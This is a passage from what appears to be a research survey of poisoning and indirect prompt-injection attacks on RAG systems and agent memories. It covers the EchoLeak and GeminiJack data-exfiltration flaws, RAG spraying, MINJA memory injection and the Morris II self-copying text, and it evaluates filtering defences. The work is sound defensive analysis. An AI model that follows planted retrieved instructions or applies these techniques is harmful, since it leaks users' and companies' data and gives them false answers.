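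This cancelling out applies to averages over many questions, but a text written for one question usually ranks near the top for it and could benefit from the same favoured position every time. Still, moving the distracting passage changed accuracy by only about two points in most comparisons, while a second planted passage added 10 to 28 points to attack success. The comparison is rough because natural distractors are not written to deceive, but it suggests that position matters much less than the planted text's wording or its share of the retrieved passages.

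Wang, Zhang and colleagues report in *Joint-GCG* that planted documents generally influence the answer more when they rank higher, and they designed their attack to rank planted documents highly. Position may not be the cause, because the close match to the question that raises a document's rank could also make it more convincing wherever it appears. *ToxicRAG* found no consistent relation between a planted document ranking first and whether the attack succeeded.

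Position may matter more for images and for long lists of results. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) tested questions about charts, placing the correct evidence at different positions among the results. As the number of results grew, accuracy fell for evidence in the middle but changed little for evidence at either end. The researchers chose the positions themselves, so the test doesn't show where a real search would put the evidence.

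Where an answer appears in its own document can also affect the final response, because it affects what the retriever finds. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) compared four versions of one embedding model, keeping the language model, the prompt and the order of passages the same. Versions trained on passages with answers concentrated in one part were worse at finding answers elsewhere, which made the final answers worse. When the retriever missed the right passage, answers scored 12.0–14.4 on a 100-point measure of word overlap, compared with 16.9–19.3 when the language model received no passages. If a retriever favours passages with the answer near the start, a planted text that opens with its claim has an advantage over a legitimate page that gives the answer further down.

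### Planted instructions and newer models

The same two studies tested planted text containing an instruction to give a certain answer. They got very different results for GPT-4o with one planted text per question and k = 5.

| Planted text | Study | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false claim (PoisonedRAG) | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 52% | 67% | 61% |
| Plain false claim (PoisonedRAG) | *One Shot Dominance* | 44% | 54% | 25% |
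| Instruction | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Instruction | *One Shot Dominance* | 38% | 49% | 25% |
| CorruptRAG, first version | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 89% | 84% | 85% |
| AuthChain | *One Shot Dominance* | 81% | 88% | 84% |

The two studies used different questions, instruction wording and scoring methods. *One Shot Dominance* looked for the attacker's phrase in the answer, while Zhang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the answer agreed with the attacker's. In a check on MS MARCO, PoisonedRAG scored 58% by phrase matching, 69% by the model judge and 73% by human readers. Scoring therefore explains part of the gap between 25% and 64%, but probably not all of it.

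A model's resistance to planted instructions also doesn't predict its resistance to false evidence. In *One Shot Dominance*, Llama 3 70B gave the answer specified in the planted instruction on only 18–22% of questions, the lowest rate of the six models on every dataset, but AuthChain still succeeded against it on 81–86%.

Warnings in the prompt also work better against planted instructions than against planted false claims. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues added a line telling GPT-4 Turbo to ignore instructions below it, the success rate of planted instructions fell by 15 to 20 percentage points, to between 57% and 78%. CorruptRAG's success rate changed by at most three points. Its text gives no explicit order, so a model can obey the warning and still accept the false claim.

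The models in both studies are old by 2026 standards. The newest, DeepSeek-V3-0324, dates from March 2025, and the others from 2024 or earlier. Their rates of following planted instructions are not estimates for current models, because developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in retrieved text. Even for one model, the rate depends heavily on the task, as Chang, Bao and colleagues found with GPT-4o in their mailbox tests. Zhou and colleagues could not confirm that their two small models followed any planted instructions.

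It may be harder to train models to resist false claims. RAG is used partly to correct outdated knowledge, so the model has to accept some documents that contradict what it learned in training. CorruptRAG and AuthChain both present their false answer as such an update. DeepSeek-V3-0324 gave AuthChain's false answer to 80–87% of questions, about as often as the older models did. When AstuteRAG made it compare the passages with what it had learned in training, the rate fell to 34% on HotpotQA and 11% on the other two datasets. This comparison offers less protection on subjects not covered by the model's training data, such as a company's internal files or later events.

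## Reports from deployed assistants and agent memories

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the collection, the retriever and the questions. Security researchers who test a commercial assistant control none of these, and often don't know which retriever it uses. Even so, they have planted text that reached the prompts of two commercial office assistants, which then leaked company data.

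### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the emails, files and chats that the employee can open, including emails from outsiders who can't use the company's Copilot themselves. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how his team at Aim Security exploited this by sending an email containing instructions for the model. When an employee later asked Copilot a question and the search returned part of that email, Copilot added sensitive information from its prompt to a web address in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the address without a click, which sent the information to the attacker.

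The email had to get past several protections, including a classifier meant to catch planted instructions, and it also had to rank well. Ravia points out that a short email has only one position in the embedding space, so only questions close to that position retrieve it. Finding out what the target is likely to ask helps, but he thinks the retrieval rate is still poor. His team instead used a method he calls RAG spraying, sending one very long email in which each section presented the same instructions as a guide to a different workplace subject, such as joining the company or taking leave. The system would split the email into many chunks, so one was likely to match whatever the employee asked.

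Ben-Tov and Sharif needed many planted passages to cover a broad mixture of questions. One long email can supply them all, and a thief may need only one passage to reach the prompt once. Suppose the email is split into 20 chunks on 20 subjects, and the search returns each chunk for a different 1% of an employee's questions. Over ten unrelated questions, any one chunk has about a 10% chance of reaching the prompt at least once, but there is an 89% chance that at least one of the 20 will.

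Spraying probably does more to increase the number of prompts that planted text enters than to increase its share of each prompt. A question about leave may retrieve only one planted chunk, the one about leave, because the others cover different subjects. More of the planted chunks will be retrieved if the mailbox contains little else about leave.

Ravia's team also considered spreading copies of a text through the index by randomly changing its characters. They found that such changes could lower a text's cosine similarity to the original to 0.7 in one OpenAI embedding model, below the model's score for two phrases on unrelated subjects, one about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. Slightly altered copies of one text could therefore occupy very different positions. The team couldn't plan such copies for Copilot because they didn't know its embedding model.

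They didn't know whether Copilot used a vector index, and Ravia assumes one only for simplicity. He reports that Copilot retrieved the long email for questions on various subjects, which shows that spraying was enough. He gives no retrieval rate and no comparison with a short email, so his account doesn't show how much spraying helped.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the timeline from public sources, without reproducing the attack. Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, with no action needed from customers, and published an advisory on June 11. The flaw is registered as CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

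Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Ravia writes, more strongly, that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Real attacks would have been hard to notice, because an attacker could include an instruction in the email for Copilot not to mention it, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack would have failed if Copilot never used emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. They acknowledge that this restriction would also exclude some relevant information.

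### GeminiJack

A similar flaw, GeminiJack, affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's office assistant, which searches a company's emails, calendars and documents. It also affected Vertex AI Search, a service for building search tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, Noma Security discovered the flaw in June 2025, reported it to Google the same day and published its findings in December.

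The attacker planted instructions in a shared document, a calendar entry or an email. Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* gives the example of an employee whose search for the company's budgets retrieves the planted document. The model then followed the instructions to look for sensitive terms in the company's data and sent the results out through an image address, much as in EchoLeak.

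EchoLeak could leak only what was already in Copilot's prompt, such as the conversation and the retrieved files, but the instructions in GeminiJack could make the model search for more data. A document that ranked well for one predictable question about budgets could therefore expose other data that the employee had permission to search. When the model can run further searches, how often a planted document is retrieved is by itself a poor guide to the harm it can do.

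Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search work with their retrieval and indexing systems. It also separated the two products, so they no longer share language-model workflows or RAG functions. This description is too general to show whether Google changed the ranking.

EchoLeak and GeminiJack show that an outsider's text could reach the model in real products and cause a leak despite existing protections. They don't show how often attackers use this route, because researchers found both flaws and published the details only after the companies had fixed them. They also don't isolate the effect of ranking from the other failures. Stricter control of image addresses would have prevented these leaks even if the planted text had ranked first for every question.

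### Morris II

Planted text can also spread from one mailbox to another. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this in a laboratory with a self-copying text called Morris II, named after a 1988 computer worm. An email assistant stored a message containing the text, later retrieved it and copied the text into new messages. Other people's assistants could then store and retrieve those messages.

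How fast such a text spreads depends partly on how often the assistant retrieves it. In mailbox tests where retrieval was almost certain, Chang, Bao and colleagues found that GPT-4o copied the retrieved text into 18% of messages and GPT-4o-mini into 64%. At those rates, if the search returned the text for 3% of drafts, an assistant using GPT-4o would have to write about 185 messages to new recipients with similar assistants to pass it on once, on average. One using GPT-4o-mini would have to write about 52. If the text ranked well enough for the search to return it for 30% of drafts, the figures would fall to about 19 and 5.

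### Agents that remember

Some agents keep records of past tasks and search them for examples when a new request arrives. This works much like searching a document collection, except that the agent writes the records itself. The agent can retrieve a planted record in any later session where it ranks high enough.

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (NeurIPS 2025), Dong, Xu and colleagues tested whether an ordinary user could plant such records without direct access to the memory. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker only sends queries. For example, the attacker might ask about a hospital patient and falsely add that this patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent reasons from that claim and stores its reasoning with the query. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve that record as an example and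 look up the wrong patient.

On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced a planted record, and the agents followed the planted reasoning on 76.8% of later questions about the victim. The tests covered medical, shopping and multiple-choice tasks. Attack success was lowest for questions about patients, at 57%, and highest for shopping with GPT-4o, at 99%.

The setup made it easy for planted records to rank well. All users shared one memory, which started out empty or with four records. The attacker then sent 10 or 15 queries per target, while other users sent 30 or 50 queries that never concerned the target. As a result, few clean records closely matched a question about the target. Dong and colleagues argue that shared memories are common and that an attacker could take over an account where memories are separate, but taking over an account is much harder than sending a query.

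They also varied the number of ordinary queries while keeping the number of attack queries the same. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Ordinary queries | Patients | Medications | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.9% | 95.6% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 61.1% | 87.8% | 97.8% |
| 75 | 44.4% | 82.2% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 31.1% | 88.9% | 97.8% |

More clean records greatly weakened the attack only for questions about patients. Dong and colleagues suggest that these questions are short and similarly structured for every patient, so records about other patients outrank the planted ones. This matches the results for document collections, where extra documents help only if they closely resemble the question.

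#### Correct records about the victim

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) object in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that a real system would already contain legitimate records. They repeated the attack on a medical agent that retrieved three records per question. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. When it started with six legitimate records, two of them about the victim, the success rates fell to 7% and 0%.

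Retrieving more records helped the attacker. With six clean records and four attack queries, success changed as follows.

| Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 27% |

If the memory contained only those ten records, retrieving ten meant retrieving everything, so the last row is weak evidence about larger memories. The study also used only one pair of patients. It describes 50 variants of the attack, but some tests probably used fewer, because the paper's table lists a rate of 6.67% for GPT-4o-mini with six clean records, which isn't possible with 50 runs.

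Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in a hospital system with millions of records. That is plausible for their agent, which ranks records by how few characters must change to turn one query into another. The same question about a different patient differs by only a few digits, so it would compete strongly with a planted record, while a million unrelated records would offer much less protection.

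Planted records can also affect questions that have nothing to do with the victim. In Dong and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, accuracy on such questions fell by about ten percentage points. The agent retrieved five records per question, of which an average of about 3.2 were clean, so planted records made up more than a third of the examples. Retrieving more records reduced this loss for other users by bringing in more clean ones, although the same change helped the attacker in Sunil and colleagues' test.

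An agent that stores every completed task could make the problem worse. After giving the doctor the wrong patient's data, it could save that exchange as another example. The new record would contain the doctor's own wording, so it might rank even higher the next time the doctor asked.

#### Memories that rewrite what they store

Many agents don't store exchanges word for word. *MemPoison* (2026) examines systems that select and summarise information before storing it, and finds MINJA less effective against them because the summary may leave out the reasoning that misleads the agent. But the paper presents a new attack designed to survive this step. Results for one attack on one type of memory are therefore weak evidence about other attacks or other types of memory.

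Planted text can also enter a memory through a web page the agent reads. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier demonstration of this, Zombie Agents, because the agent had to store the same text hundreds of times for the attack to work. Removing duplicates from the memory would have stopped the attack.

Screening records before storage has had mixed results. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o look for queries that redirect one patient's data to another, and it caught 131 of 135 attack queries in the patient tests. The same check caught none of the 135 in the shopping tests. A more general check caught 53 of the shopping attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries in the patient tests.

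Sunil and colleagues had a model score how trustworthy each record was. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates, including legitimate ones, which left the memory empty. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 with the highest possible score, and 54 of them were planted. A filter that later removed records with low scores would have kept all 54 planted records.

### How common planted instructions are on the web

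For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions. The addresses came from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers checked the matches partly by hand to exclude tutorials and news articles, and confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million.

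This count is a minimum for the pages they searched, because the method misses unfamiliar wording, most other languages, text in images, and pages that show different content to AI agents. It also doesn't count planted false claims, which don't have to contain any telltale phrase. Common Crawl doesn't include private mailboxes or company files, and no comparable survey of those appears to exist.

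Site operators had added 81% of the instructions to their own pages. Another 18% were in material that outsiders had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and similar contributions. More than half of the operators' instructions were in the headers that a server sends with a page, which a RAG system that indexes only the page's text would not store.

To study what the planted instructions were for, Khodayari and colleagues added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387 instructions. Most were meant to disrupt automated readers, for example by making them output nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, and 3,100 were meant to expose bots. Around 1,500 promoted a product, person or source, and only 13 were meant to steal data. The promotional group includes 542 demands to be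 cited, found on two hosts, that resemble the claims of authority in AuthChain.

Of the Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained instructions in that copy. This figure overstates how long planted text typically lasts, because a snapshot is more likely to include long-lived pages than short-lived ones. When the researchers visited live pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions placed in ordinary page elements were gone, although some sites may have hidden them from the automated browser.

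Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages that each contained one of 100 instructions, with each page in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text, the format closest to what many RAG systems store, and 8% for small models reading plain text. The researchers gave the models the pages directly, so the test doesn't show whether a search would have returned them. It also doesn't cover agents that can act on what they read.

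Google ran a similar scan of Common Crawl, excluding social media, and found that most of the flagged text was educational material. Khodayari and colleagues cite Google's finding that malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but note that Google didn't estimate how common they were overall. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the company as saying it didn't find a significant number of advanced attacks, such as those using data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

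## Trials of filters that act before text enters the prompt

A filter between the ranking and the prompt can keep planted text from the model. An operator needs to know how often it fails to do so and how often it withholds clean passages. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of RAG defences and found that 12 did not report how often the defence withheld clean passages at the setting it would use in practice.

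### SearchInject

Zhou, Jing and colleagues report both rates for SearchInject, a filter against planted instructions. For each query, it gives the 100 highest-ranked pages a risk score:

$$s=\sigma(b+\beta_1 r+\beta_2 a+\beta_3 i+\beta_4 ar+\beta_5 ir)$$

Here $r$ is the page's relevance to the query. The signal $a$ measures signs of search manipulation, such as query words packed into the title, heavy repetition, or text copied from another page. The signal $i$ measures how closely the page resembles an instruction, based on short runs of words and characters. The researchers fitted the constant $b$ and the weights $\beta$ on labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The last two terms let manipulation or instruction-like text count differently on a highly relevant page.

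The filter withholds every page that scores above 0.974 and fills the ten places in the prompt with the remaining pages in their original order. Zhou, Jing and colleagues used 154 queries to choose the threshold that caught the most planted pages (80%) while withholding at most 0.5% of clean ones.

The filter was then tested on 5,183 scientific abstracts with 300 new queries and four types of planted page. *Title stuffing* repeats the query's key words in the title and first sentence. A *doorway* page opens with a summary written for the query. A *near duplicate* copies most of a relevant abstract and adds the planted instruction. *Hidden metadata* puts the query's words in indexed fields outside the visible text.

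| Retriever | Exposure@10, no filter | Exposure@10, filter | Clean NDCG@10, no filter | Clean NDCG@10, filter | Clean pages withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.9408 | 0.1583 | 0.6602 | 0.6584 | 0.59% |
| Hybrid | 0.9158 | 0.1508 | 0.4606 | 0.4593 | 0.62% |
| LSA | 0.8450 | 0.1375 | 0.3000 | 0.2987 | 0.65% |

Latent semantic analysis (LSA) is an older method that compresses word counts into vectors. The hybrid retriever averages it with BM25. Exposure fell by 83–84% with each retriever, while clean ranking quality fell by at most 0.0018. The filter wrongly withheld slightly more than the target of 0.5% of clean pages, because a threshold chosen on one set of queries can produce a different rate on another.

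An attacker who chose the right type of page or instruction would do better than these averages. Under BM25, the filter cut exposure from 100% to 8% for title stuffing, but only to 23% for doorway pages. Under hybrid ranking, planted requests about sentiment that read like ordinary questions still reached the top ten half the time.

#### Filters that use one signal

Zhou, Jing and colleagues also tried filtering on manipulation or instruction likeness alone. The table gives averages over the three retrievers.

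| Filter | Exposure@10 | Change in clean NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of manipulation only | 0.1436 | −0.1113 |
| Likeness to an instruction only | 0.4169 | −0.0071 |
| Combined | 0.1489 | −0.0014 |

Checking only for manipulation stopped slightly more planted pages than the combined filter, but it reduced clean ranking quality by almost a quarter. One likely reason is that good pages also repeat the query's words, the same problem that made Sung and colleagues' word-overlap rule harm ranking quality. Checking only for instructions had little effect on ranking quality but left exposure above 40%.

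The combined filter did better in the comparison, but each filter had its own threshold, so they didn't withhold the same share of clean pages. With a more lenient threshold, the manipulation filter might have withheld far fewer of them. Zhou, Jing and colleagues also didn't test a version without the last two terms of the formula, so the benefit of those terms is unknown.

Lowering the rank of risky pages instead of withholding them gave inconsistent results. Exposure fell to 8% under the hybrid, where NDCG@10 also dropped by 0.062, but stayed at 88% under BM25.

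#### What the test leaves out

None of the three retrievers is a modern dense model. All four page types appeared during development, so the test covers new queries and new kinds of instruction but not new ways of building a page. The attacker also didn't adapt to the filter.

In the follow-up with two small language models, the filter removed the planted page from 83 of 104 prompts. But the researchers had confirmed no successful attacks even without the filter, so the test can't show that removing the page from prompts reduces successful attacks.

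A filter that detects instructions may also miss planted false claims. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested a different content filter on an agent's memory. The filter caught 83% of indirect prompt injections but none of 360 planted false statements. Those statements read like ordinary conversation, and a filter would need the right answer to spot them.

### Clustering similar passages

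An attacker who plants several texts for one question often writes them with the same language model and the same false answer, so they tend to resemble each other more than clean passages do. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this resemblance to find the planted texts.

In the first stage, TrustRAG divides the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings. It then measures the similarity of passages within each group, using cosine similarity and shared word sequences, and removes a group whose passages are too alike. In the second stage, the language model compares the remaining passages with what it learned in training and resolves conflicts.

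The table shows attack success with Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, with five retrieved passages and PoisonedRAG as the attack.

| Planted texts | No defence | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering works well against two or more similar texts. When all five passages were planted, the model's accuracy was 67%, close to the 70% it scored with no documents, so the first stage probably removed nearly everything. That is a good outcome only for questions the model can answer from its training.

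A single planted text has no copies to cluster with, so TrustRAG's first stage almost never identified one. It scored 3.1 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed planted texts and false alarms. This makes the drop from 73% to 50% hard to explain, and with GPT-4o the drop was only from 39% to 35%. CorruptRAG and AuthChain need just one planted text, so protection against them would have to come from the second stage. CRCP, Nie and colleagues' attack on longer pipelines, still succeeded on most questions against TrustRAG.

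The first stage also removes many clean passages. When no text was planted, it removed 15% of passages on Natural Questions, 18% on HotpotQA and 29% on MS MARCO. Llama's accuracy fell from 71% to 65% on Natural Questions but hardly changed on the other two. Without the check for shared word sequences, the first stage removed about half of the clean passages. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests on Natural Questions and on medical, financial and legal collections, the first stage removed an average of 24% of clean passages, about 40 times SearchInject's rate.

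*GuardRAG* (2026) reports that a newer filter strikes a better balance between removing planted documents and keeping clean ones. The filter removed at least 95% of planted documents on average and at most 10% of clean ones, with the rates varying by attack.

#### Giveaways in the test texts

High detection rates may be partly due to how researchers write the planted texts. PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question at the start of each one. Kumar and Sahaym found that at least eight of the 21 evaluations used texts containing the question, and five others used texts that stood out for their length or repetition.

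One trial tested RAGuard, a filter that checks for unusual wording and unusually high similarity to the query, on the original PoisonedRAG texts with only the question deleted. The retriever still returned 93% of the texts for their target questions, but RAGuard missed 76% of them, up from 19% when the question was included.

In a second test, on medical documents, Kumar and Sahaym padded the planted texts with shuffled words until they were as long as the clean ones. TrustRAG's first stage went from missing none of the planted texts to missing 83%. A filter that Kumar and Sahaym had trained went from missing none to missing 99% at its fixed threshold. It still scored most planted texts as more suspicious than clean ones, and with a new threshold that withheld 5% of clean passages, it missed only 32%. SearchInject also relies on a fixed threshold, so a change in the attacker's style could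 weaken it in the same way, but nobody has tested this.

The two studies disagree about whether the planted texts in TrustRAG's own evaluation contained the question. Zhou, Lee and colleagues write that they removed it, while Kumar and Sahaym report that the published code leaves it in. In a comparison from the TrustRAG paper, the two stages together kept attack success at 14% or below with or without the question in the texts, but that result doesn't show how well the clustering stage works alone.

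Kumar and Sahaym's measures of these giveaways are a reason for caution about benchmarks, but they don't reliably forecast results for individual combinations of collection, attack and filter. They predicted the wrong direction in 40 of 90 such cases.

### Duplicates and limits per source

Removing exact duplicates takes little computation but is easy to evade. Zou and colleagues computed a hash (a short code that depends on every character) for each text in the collection and removed texts whose hashes matched. PoisonedRAG's success rate didn't change on any dataset, because GPT-4 had worded each planted text differently.

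*CPA-RAG* (2025) reports that duplicate filtering lowered PoisonedRAG's success by an average of 19.2% across three language models. The filter may also have removed near-copies, which an exact hash can't detect. Filtering lowered the success of the study's own attack, which varies its wording more, by only 6.5%.

*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) tested the removal of exact duplicates in a system that retrieves pairs of images and text. This lowered attack success from 98% to 54% on one dataset when the planted images were identical, but had no effect when they differed. Removing duplicates still leaves one copy, which is often enough for the attack to succeed.

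Catching near-copies requires a looser comparison, which can also remove clean text. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, a filter for exact and near duplicates withheld 3.9% of clean passages. The filter compared embeddings, and Ravia's team had found that random character changes could give copies of one text quite dissimilar embeddings.

Removing duplicates can also discard useful repetition and would presumably cancel the gain that Pereira and colleagues found from a clean second copy of the collection.

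A per-source limit admits at most a fixed number of chunks from each source, even if the chunks share no wording. No published study appears to have measured its effect on exposure, answers or clean retrieval. It would probably do little against EchoLeak's long email, because one question might retrieve only one of the email's chunks.

The operator also has to decide what counts as a source. If each document counts separately, an attacker can get around the limit by posting several. If a whole website counts as one source, a limit of one chunk per source would admit only one passage from Wikipedia, even for a question that needs facts from three articles. The limit could also exclude the second half of an answer that spans two chunks of a long manual.

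### Maximal marginal relevance

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein proposed in 1998, chooses passages one at a time and penalises each candidate for resembling those already chosen:

$$\text{next}=\underset{d\in R\setminus S}{\arg\max}\left[\lambda\,\text{sim}(q,d)-(1-\lambda)\max_{s\in S}\text{sim}(d,s)\right]$$

$R$ is the set of candidates, $S$ is the set already chosen, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the method reproduces the ordinary ranking. Lower values give more weight to variety.

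Suppose the library's visitor posts the wrong Saturday hours twice, so the collection contains chunk B and an identical chunk B′. The retriever returns the four best candidates, A, B, B′ and C, and the prompt has room for three. Ordinary ranking would choose A, B and B′, so two of the three chunks in the prompt would be false.

With $\lambda$ = 0.5, MMR first chooses A, the most relevant chunk. It then compares the others.

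| Candidate | Similarity to query | Similarity to A | Score for second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or B′ | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.5 × 0.96 − 0.5 × 0.86 = 0.05 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.5 × 0.86 − 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.075 |

C, the notice about holiday closures, takes second place. Only copies of the visitor's comment are left, so one of them takes third. The planted share falls from two-thirds to one-third, but the false hours still reach the model.

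The result depends heavily on the settings. At $\lambda$ = 0.7, MMR chooses A, B and B′, just as ordinary ranking does. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and the whole collection as candidates, the café's soup recipe ranks second with a score of 0.12 because it is so unlike A, and C ranks third. This keeps both copies of the false hours out of the prompt but adds an irrelevant recipe. Embeddings with only two dimensions exaggerate this effect, but MMR also trades relevance for variety in higher dimensions.

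In Sung and colleagues' experiment, MMR did not reduce exposure. Exposure is the same whether a prompt contains one planted copy or five, so the experiment couldn't show whether MMR reduces the planted text's share of the context. No one appears to have published a measurement of that effect.

MMR could even help an attacker who plants a single text. Clean passages that agree on the right answer often resemble each other, so MMR may drop some of them as redundant while keeping a false passage with different wording. Losing those clean passages could matter, because adding correct passages greatly reduced the success of a plain false claim in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tests.

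### Similarity cutoffs

An operator can discard every chunk that scores below a minimum similarity to the query. This rarely stops planted text, because a planted chunk in the top k scores higher than the k-th best clean chunk. Any minimum high enough to exclude the planted chunk would also exclude that clean chunk.

A minimum score can even increase the planted share of the prompt. In the original library example, the top three chunks score 0.97, 0.96 and 0.86, and the second is the planted comment. A minimum of 0.90 removes only the third chunk, the holiday notice, so the planted share rises from one-third to one-half. A minimum is more useful for questions that the collection doesn't cover, where a weakly matching planted chunk might otherwise enter the prompt.

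*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) shows that planted documents often lie very close to their target query. According to the paper, a filter based on embeddings alone could miss planted documents and reject relevant ones.

How much a similarity cutoff harms ordinary retrieval depends on the embedding model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), which studies a different kind of attack, measured this effect. With e5-large-v2, a cutoff of 0.75 did no harm. With LaBSE, cutoffs reduced Recall@1000 from 0.54 to nearly zero. An operator therefore can't copy a cutoff from another system, and may have to choose a new one after changing models.

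An upper limit on similarity makes more sense against text that copies the question. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) introduces RAGuard, which retrieves extra passages and removes those with suspicious similarity or wording. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, RAGuard withheld 9.8% of clean passages. Its miss rate was high after they deleted the copied question, which shows that an attacker can easily avoid this kind of check. An upper limit could also exclude a legitimate FAQ page that uses the user's exact words.

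### Trusted and untrusted sources

An operator can filter text by its source instead of its content. The strictest filter of this kind admits only documents on an approved list. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested such a list on a collection of building regulations. The retrieval rate for planted text fell from 0.969 to zero. In one run, about 55 planted chunks per attacked query were still among the candidates, but none of the 2,876 chunks that reached the model came from the 360 planted documents.

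The list of approved documents worked because it excluded the planted ones, so the system didn't have to check whether they were false. This approach suits a fixed set of official texts. It can't help if an attacker edits an approved document, and an assistant that reads incoming email can't have every sender approved in advance.

The complete defence in that study also reduced attack success to zero, but a later stage, which checked each answer against its evidence, withheld answers for 73% of clean queries. In one attack test, turning on all the defences stopped the system from giving wrong answers but did not make it give correct ones; it gave no answer.

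#### Giving trusted text a higher score

A gentler method adds a bonus to the relevance score of text from trusted sources. Karunanidhi tested this on Aegis, his company's memory system for agents, using a benchmark of questions about past conversations. Planted false statements, which made up 1.2% of the memory, lowered accuracy from 85% to 30%.

The default bonus gave no measurable protection. It could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175, but the planted statements had gained 0.32 in similarity because their wording resembled the questions.

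A larger bonus worked for a different reason. It put untrusted text 0.245 points behind, and similarity could add at most 0.45 points to the score. To outrank a trusted memory, an untrusted one therefore needed a similarity to the question more than 0.54 higher, which almost never happened. When most of the untrusted text was harmless and the answers were in trusted memories, accuracy rose from 32% to 70%. When the answers were in untrusted memories, the system retrieved none of the evidence for any of 120 questions, and accuracy was 4%.

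Karunanidhi concludes that no setting of this bonus would both resist planted text and preserve useful untrusted text, at least for the range of similarities tested. The findings are unfavourable to his company's product, which makes them more credible, but they cover only one system. They also depend on the trust labels being right, and an agent that summarises an untrusted page could store the summary as its own trusted memory.

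#### Separate indexes

Karunanidhi proposed limiting how many retrieved chunks can come from untrusted text, but did not build or test this. An operator could do it by searching trusted and untrusted indexes separately and reserving, for example, four of five places for trusted chunks. Untrusted text would then make up at most 20% of the retrieved chunks, however highly it ranked.

However, reserving a place in the prompt for untrusted text could increase exposure to planted text. In a single index, a planted chunk competes with every trusted chunk, but to fill the reserved place it only has to outscore other untrusted chunks. A false claim on a subject that official pages cover well might never enter the prompt under ordinary ranking, but could easily fill the reserved place. Limiting the number of untrusted chunks without guaranteeing a minimum would avoid this, because they would still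 have to compete with trusted ones.

### Recommendations without a measured effect

OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, a widely used guide from a software security non-profit, recommends separating groups of users with access controls, accepting data only from trusted and verified sources, reviewing combined data sets, and keeping permanent logs of what the system retrieves. It gives no measurements for any of these.

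The approved list for building regulations is the closest test of the advice to accept only trusted sources, and it supports that advice for a closed collection. No published study appears to have tested how much the other three measures reduce exposure or attack success. In Dong and colleagues' tests, one user's text reached another user's prompts through shared memories. Separating users should prevent this kind of leak between customers, including through uploads, but it doesn't stop an outsider from emailing the victim. Logs can help an operator find a planted chunk that the system retrieves unusually often, but only after it has entered some prompts.

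*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends drawing on diverse sources and keeping a record of each chunk's origin after splitting a document. Without that record, the system can't apply a limit per source or a trust weight. The nearest evidence on diversity comes from Sung and colleagues, who found that MMR left exposure as high as before, though MMR varies the passages and not necessarily their sources.

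OWASP also describes a job applicant who hides instructions in white text on a white background, and it suggests tools that detect hidden content. These tools wouldn't catch a false claim in visible text, such as the visitor's comment about the library's hours.

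## Proofs that limit what a minority of passages can do

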